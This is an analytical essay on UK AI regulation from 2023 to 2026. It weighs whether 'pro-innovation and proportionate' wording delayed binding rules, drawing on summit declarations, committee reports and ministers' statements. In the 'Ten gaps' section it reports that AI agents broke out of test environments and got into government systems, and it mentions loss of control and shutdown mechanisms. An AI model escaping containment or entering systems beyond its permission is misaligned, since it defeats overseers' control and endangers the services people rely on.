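The word "proportionate" reappeared in a text signed in Paris on 9 November 2026, in which developers of frontier models commit to support independent evaluation "where appropriate and proportionate to the risk". The leaders of nine countries, including Britain, France, Canada and Japan, signed it together with nine companies, among them OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft. The US and China did not sign. The Élysée published the text as the *Paris Call for AI safety and security* (2026), and the Dutch government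 published it as the *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (2026).

This states the balance sense outright, since the more dangerous the model, the stronger the case for letting outsiders examine it. But companies can avoid outside evaluation by citing "where appropriate" or a further condition that evaluations should be consistent with "existing practices and arrangements". Developers also promise, without such qualifications, to build mechanisms for shutting down models under their control, even during training and internal use, which the Seoul ministers' promise about frameworks had not covered. Stanciuc (2026) reported in *AI firms sign Macron’s Paris Call* that CeSIA, a French AI safety group, thought the text was too weak.

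In September 2026, leaders and ministers from 21 countries and the European Commission called for mandatory testing of frontier models before release, according to *Dutch government publishes frontier AI control call* (Stanciuc, 2026). No summit declaration had gone that far. The signatories did not include the US, China, Britain, France or India. Britain, France and India had all hosted or co-hosted AI summits, as had South Korea, which Stanciuc does not mention.

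The next summit will take place in Geneva on 21 and 22 June 2027. According to the Swiss Federal Office of Communications' *Geneva AI Summit 2027* (2026), its theme is "Bridging Innovation and Trust", and its two priorities are to seize the opportunities of AI and to foster "trustworthy, responsible and safe use", which the Swiss organisers call complementary. They have kept the Bletchley pairing but replaced risks with trust, and they want the agenda to leave room for new developments.

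## Does the wording hold back binding rules?

To blame the phrase "pro-innovation and proportionate" for the lack of binding rules on AI, a critic has to show that it puts the burden of proof on people who want a rule, treats safety rules and innovation as opposed, and is vague enough to let a government delay a law without rejecting it. In 2023 a group of academics and a group of campaigners each made part of this case, but neither was writing about the Bletchley clause. The academics were criticising the British white paper, and the campaigners were criticising voluntary measures.

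### The burden of proof

In *Artificial intelligence regulation in the United Kingdom*, Roberts, Babuta and colleagues (2023) assessed the white paper more than five months before the Bletchley summit. They saw advantages in leaving AI to existing regulators. High-risk medical decisions need closer scrutiny than supply chain logistics, and a regulator who knows the sector can act without waiting for a new statute. The College of Policing, for example, had already issued national guidance on live facial recognition. But they objected that central government was increasingly "promoting innovation through weakening checks". They thought the danger was greatest with general-purpose systems, which affect many sectors.

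The "due regard" duty in the white paper fits this complaint. It was modest and applied only to regulators, but ministers still delayed it because, as Roberts and colleagues explain, they feared that introducing statutory requirements too early would harm innovation. A stricter duty on AI developers therefore had little chance.

A defender of waiting can reply that early rules are often wrong, and Roberts and colleagues give an example. By spring 2023 the EU's draft AI Act already dealt poorly with large language models, and policymakers had to revise it. Roberts and colleagues warned that such revisions would be impossible once the Act had passed, which was too pessimistic, since the EU amended it in 2026. But the amending law appeared only nine days before the original deadline for high-risk uses, so companies that had prepared on time had spent money earlier than they needed to.

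This is a good argument for drafting rules carefully and reviewing them often, but a weaker one for having no rules, because badly designed systems harm people while rules are delayed.

### Safety rules and innovation as rivals

Some civil society participants at the Bletchley summit argued that product safety rules make innovation possible instead of obstructing it, and pointed to medicine, cars and aircraft as examples. The signatories of their joint statement, the AI Now Institute's *Civil society summit attendees urge prioritizing regulation to address well established harms*, included the Ada Lovelace Institute, the Center for Democracy & Technology and the Centre for Long-Term Resilience.

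The signatories wanted "enforceable regulatory mandates, not self-regulatory or voluntary measures". They said governments should start by enforcing existing laws, then add new ones on independent testing, liability and redress, with powers for regulators to impose sanctions. They objected to letting companies "mark their own homework". They did not mention the Declaration.

The white paper contains a similar argument about product safety law, so ministers and campaigners agreed that safety rules can help innovation. They disagreed about whether AI needed new rules enforced by penalties.

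The comparison with aircraft works best where customers cannot judge safety themselves and one disaster could make them avoid the whole industry. AI has some of these features. Still, the comparison does not prove that any particular AI rule would do more good than harm. Drug regulators, for example, make people more willing to take medicines but also delay some good ones.

### Vagueness and delay

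The EU is the obvious counterexample to the claim that vague wording leads to delay, because it endorsed the Bletchley Declaration and then adopted the AI Act. However, it had been working on the Act long before the summit. Its example shows that the clause does not stop a government that has already decided to legislate, but such wording might still make it easier for an undecided government to wait.

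Britain is a better test because its ministers championed the phrase and its governments later considered, then promised, binding rules for the most powerful models.

### What British governments promised

British governments were reluctant to legislate on AI before they called their AI policy "pro-innovation". In 2018 the government agreed with a House of Lords committee that "blanket AI-specific regulation, at this stage, would be inappropriate", as Roberts and colleagues recount. It left AI to the existing regulators. The wording therefore cannot have caused the original reluctance, though it may have helped prolong it.

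In February 2024, three months after Bletchley, the Conservative government published its response to the consultation on the white paper. The government kept the due-regard duty under review instead of introducing it. It also considered binding duties for the few companies that develop the most capable general-purpose models, and accepted that every country would eventually have to legislate.

But before legislating, the government said, ministers would have to conclude that voluntary measures and existing legal powers were not enough, and be confident that a law would not unduly dampen innovation and competition. This clearly requires ministers to justify regulation in light of its effect on innovation, although the test comes from a domestic policy paper and the government could have written it without the Bletchley clause.

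Labour went further in its 2024 election manifesto, promising "binding regulation on the handful of companies developing the most powerful AI models". In the King's Speech that July, the new government said it would seek to establish appropriate legislation, but its list of bills did not include one on AI. A year later, in the letter from Baroness Twycross, it still described its AI legislation as planned.

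The due-regard duty made no more progress. In a June 2026 debate, a speaker was still asking for principles to have "a statutory footing" (Parallel Parliament, 2026). The speaker also quoted the Ada Lovelace Institute's view that the government's approach was "increasingly out of step with public attitudes".

Labour's record counts against the view that the wording holds back binding rules, because the party campaigned on "binding regulation" and then did not deliver it. A critic could fairly reply that the old vocabulary survived inside the government, as the letter from Twycross shows, but the vocabulary may be a result of the government's caution rather than a cause of it.

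### Pressure for a law in 2026

The Joint Committee on Human Rights, a committee of MPs and peers, criticised the balance of government policy in *Human Rights and the Regulation of AI* (September 2026). It wrote that the government's approach "has been to focus on the growth benefits", although it credited the government with important steps on national security. It found the law on AI "patchy and confused" and thought that developers had far too much freedom to pass liability on to the organisations that use their systems. This supports the view that an emphasis on innovation affected policy, but the committee was describing the government's priorities and did not trace them to any particular wording.

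Howse (2026) reported in *UK providers face wider reporting under cyber bill* that ministers were by then exploring ways to restrict access to AI systems that pose serious national security risks. Later that month Narayan (2026), the minister for AI, told the chair of the Commons business committee that the government was keeping "the full range of potential interventions under consideration". Like the Bletchley signatories, who agreed on what countries "should consider", he did not commit to any specific intervention.

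Narayan sounded more definite at the Labour Party conference, where he said he would not "do a bill for the sake of doing a bill", according to *UK wants to lead the world on frontier AI safety* (Breese, 2026). He argued that Britain lacked the energy and data centres to build superintelligence, and that copyright law already made it illegal to develop a frontier language model there. John Buyers, a lawyer at CMS, thought Narayan was "overstating the position". A developer who copies unlicensed material risks a civil lawsuit from its owners, but the law does not forbid training as such.

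Even if Narayan were right about copyright, his argument covers only models built in Britain. British hospitals and banks mostly use models from abroad, and a copyright claim would not help a hospital after one of those models had broken into its network.

#### The October amendment

On 12 October, Narayan (2026) told Parliament in *Artificial Intelligence Policy* that "we cannot rely solely on the companies" to assess and manage the risks of their own technology. He announced plans for responding to serious incidents involving AI agents, systems that carry out tasks on their own. He also said the government was considering how to strengthen the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill, which was already before the House of Lords and aims to protect services such as health, energy and drinking water. He wanted organisations to identify and report near misses, and mentioned loss of control over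 AI as well as cyberattacks.

A week later the government tabled an amendment to the bill. Accounts of it differ a good deal:

- Telecompaper's *UK govt moves to enhance protections against AI cyber threats* presents it as a way for the government to learn how AI cyber incidents happen and to prevent repeats. Consultation with industry and secondary legislation, meaning detailed rules that ministers make under an Act, would follow.
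- Smith (2026), in *Britain is quietly seeking powers over foreign AI firms*, an opinion piece, reads it as giving the government "very broad discretion" to inspect AI companies anywhere in the world and to make them test their models, with sanctions for those that refuse. A developer could fall within the bill as a "critical supplier" because an energy company uses its model.

Both may be right if one describes the purpose of the powers and the other their possible scope. On Smith's reading, the government was seeking binding powers over frontier developers in the same autumn that its AI minister saw no need for an AI bill. Those powers would reach developers through their customers in essential services, and their effect would depend largely on the later rules.

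#### Ten gaps

The Commons business committee, which has Labour, Conservative and Liberal Democrat members, published its own findings on 18 November. In the Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee's *Guardrails for growth* (2026), the MPs stated that Britain "does not have a legislative framework for frontier AI safety and governance". They listed ten gaps, which fall roughly into three groups:

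- **Before release:** no statutory power to examine models, no independent check of companies' safety claims, no required evidence of safety, and too little control over training, containment and internal use.
- **At release and afterwards:** no mandatory reporting of incidents, no power to restrict or halt deployment, and too few safeguards for releases that nobody can reverse, such as publishing a model for anyone to download.
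- **Throughout:** no definition of acceptable harm, weak liability and redress, and weak protection for whistleblowers.

Several of these gaps concern the AI Security Institute (AISI), the government body that tests advanced models. AISI is not a regulator and depends on companies' voluntary cooperation. As the MPs pointed out, this does not guarantee that it will see a model before release or that anyone will act if it disagrees with the company about safety.

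The MPs recommended a combination of measures, including targeted laws, a statutory duty on developers to prevent harm and an international convention. Their case was partly economic. Using OECD estimates, they calculated that AI could add up to £38 billion a year to British output, but argued that it will not spread through the economy if people do not trust it. AI agents had recently damaged that trust by breaking out of test environments and getting into government systems.

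The committee used a pro-innovation argument to support binding rules, much as the campaigners had at Bletchley. Michelle Donelan had also linked trust to adoption in the white paper, but concluded that non-statutory principles were enough to begin with. The same goal can lead to either policy, depending on how much people trust voluntary arrangements.

### International agreement first

The government preferred to work with other countries first. Breese reported that Andy Burnham, the new prime minister, told the Labour conference he would use Britain's G20 presidency in 2027 to put AI "centre stage". A "new global code" would follow, to capture AI's benefits "whilst being clear-eyed about its risks". Like the Bletchley Declaration, this wording pairs benefits with risks, and it commits a government to no more than taking the risks into account.

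The Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee also wants Britain to use the presidency to help secure a global convention on AI safety and security. But it wants domestic measures in the short and medium term too.

A global code could take a long time. The G20 includes the United States and China, and the declarations both countries endorsed at the Bletchley and New Delhi summits imposed no binding duties. A "code" need not be binding either. International agreement would address a real problem, since a British law alone cannot control AI training in California or Shenzhen. But it is a less convincing reason to postpone every domestic measure, because Britain could protect whistleblowers or require British hospitals to report AI incidents without anyone else's agreement.

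### Reynolds's reason: access to models

Jonathan Reynolds, the business secretary, gave a different reason for not legislating in a BBC interview on 6 December. He said it was "not as easy" as passing a law to make the risks go away (Corbett, 2026, *UK cannot pass a law to make AI risks go away*). His main worry was that Britain might legislate and find it had "lost access to the frontier models" (Constantin, 2026, *UK business secretary rejects AI law over access to frontier models*). He opposed making independent testing before release a legal duty, and said no country could pass such a law on its own. He thought proposing rules with nobody to regulate was as bad as having all the players and no rules.

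Liam Byrne, who chairs the business committee, replied that Parliament can still set the terms for AI sold in Britain. The EU's Act applies to foreign companies in this way. But the EU is a much larger market than Britain, and a company that would accept costly rules to sell there might not do so for British customers alone.

Smith cites research by the Centre for the Governance of AI, which found that companies had delayed or withheld 7% of model releases in the UK, which had no AI law, and 11% in the EU, which had its AI Act, compared with the US. Some of the four-point difference may have had other causes, such as data protection or competition law. On these figures, binding rules seem to reduce access to models somewhat, but not to come close to eliminating it.

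The figures are less informative about AISI, which needs to see models *before* release. Constantin mentions a Guardian report that officials feared AISI could lose its early access to American tools if a new regulator were created. The government says it cannot rely solely on the companies, but it relies on their goodwill for the access it needs to check them. A legal right to test models would end that dependence if companies complied, but AISI could end up with less access than it has now if they stopped offering their models in Britain.

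Pressure could also come from Washington. Narayan said that keeping AISI's access had taken work with the US government as well as the laboratories. Some developers want binding rules. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, published in November 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, proposed legislation that would include mandatory risk assessments and outside testing. Axios reported that David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, called the plan "regulatory capture", meaning that companies would shape the rules to suit themselves. A similar British proposal might meet more opposition from the White House than from Anthropic.

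### Keeping the wording and the cause apart

The reasons that British ministers have given for not legislating have changed over time:

| When | Who | Main reason given |
|---|---|---|
| 2018 | Conservative government | Existing regulators are best placed to judge |
| March 2023 | Donelan | Early legislation could burden businesses |
| February 2024 | Conservative government | Risks not yet well enough understood; a law must not unduly dampen innovation |
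| Autumn 2026 | Narayan | Nobody can build superintelligence in Britain anyway |
| December 2026 | Reynolds | A law could cost Britain access to frontier models |

The reasons from 2023 and 2024 closely match the phrase "pro-innovation and proportionate", which is unsurprising because the same government wrote both. The phrase is therefore good evidence of what ministers wanted, but the match does little to show that the wording influenced them.

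Reynolds's reason does not depend on the phrase, though he could have called a testing law disproportionate, since he thinks it would do Britain more harm than good. A government that cared only about safety would share part of his worry, because AISI cannot test a model it cannot access. American companies could still have withheld their models from Britain if the Bletchley signatories had called for binding rules instead.

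The wording probably had more influence on how officials approached the question. Under the February 2024 conditions, someone proposing a law had to show that it would not unduly dampen innovation, while someone proposing to wait did not have to show that waiting was safe. A government could remove that imbalance by asking both sides for evidence, while still using the words "pro-innovation" and "proportionate".
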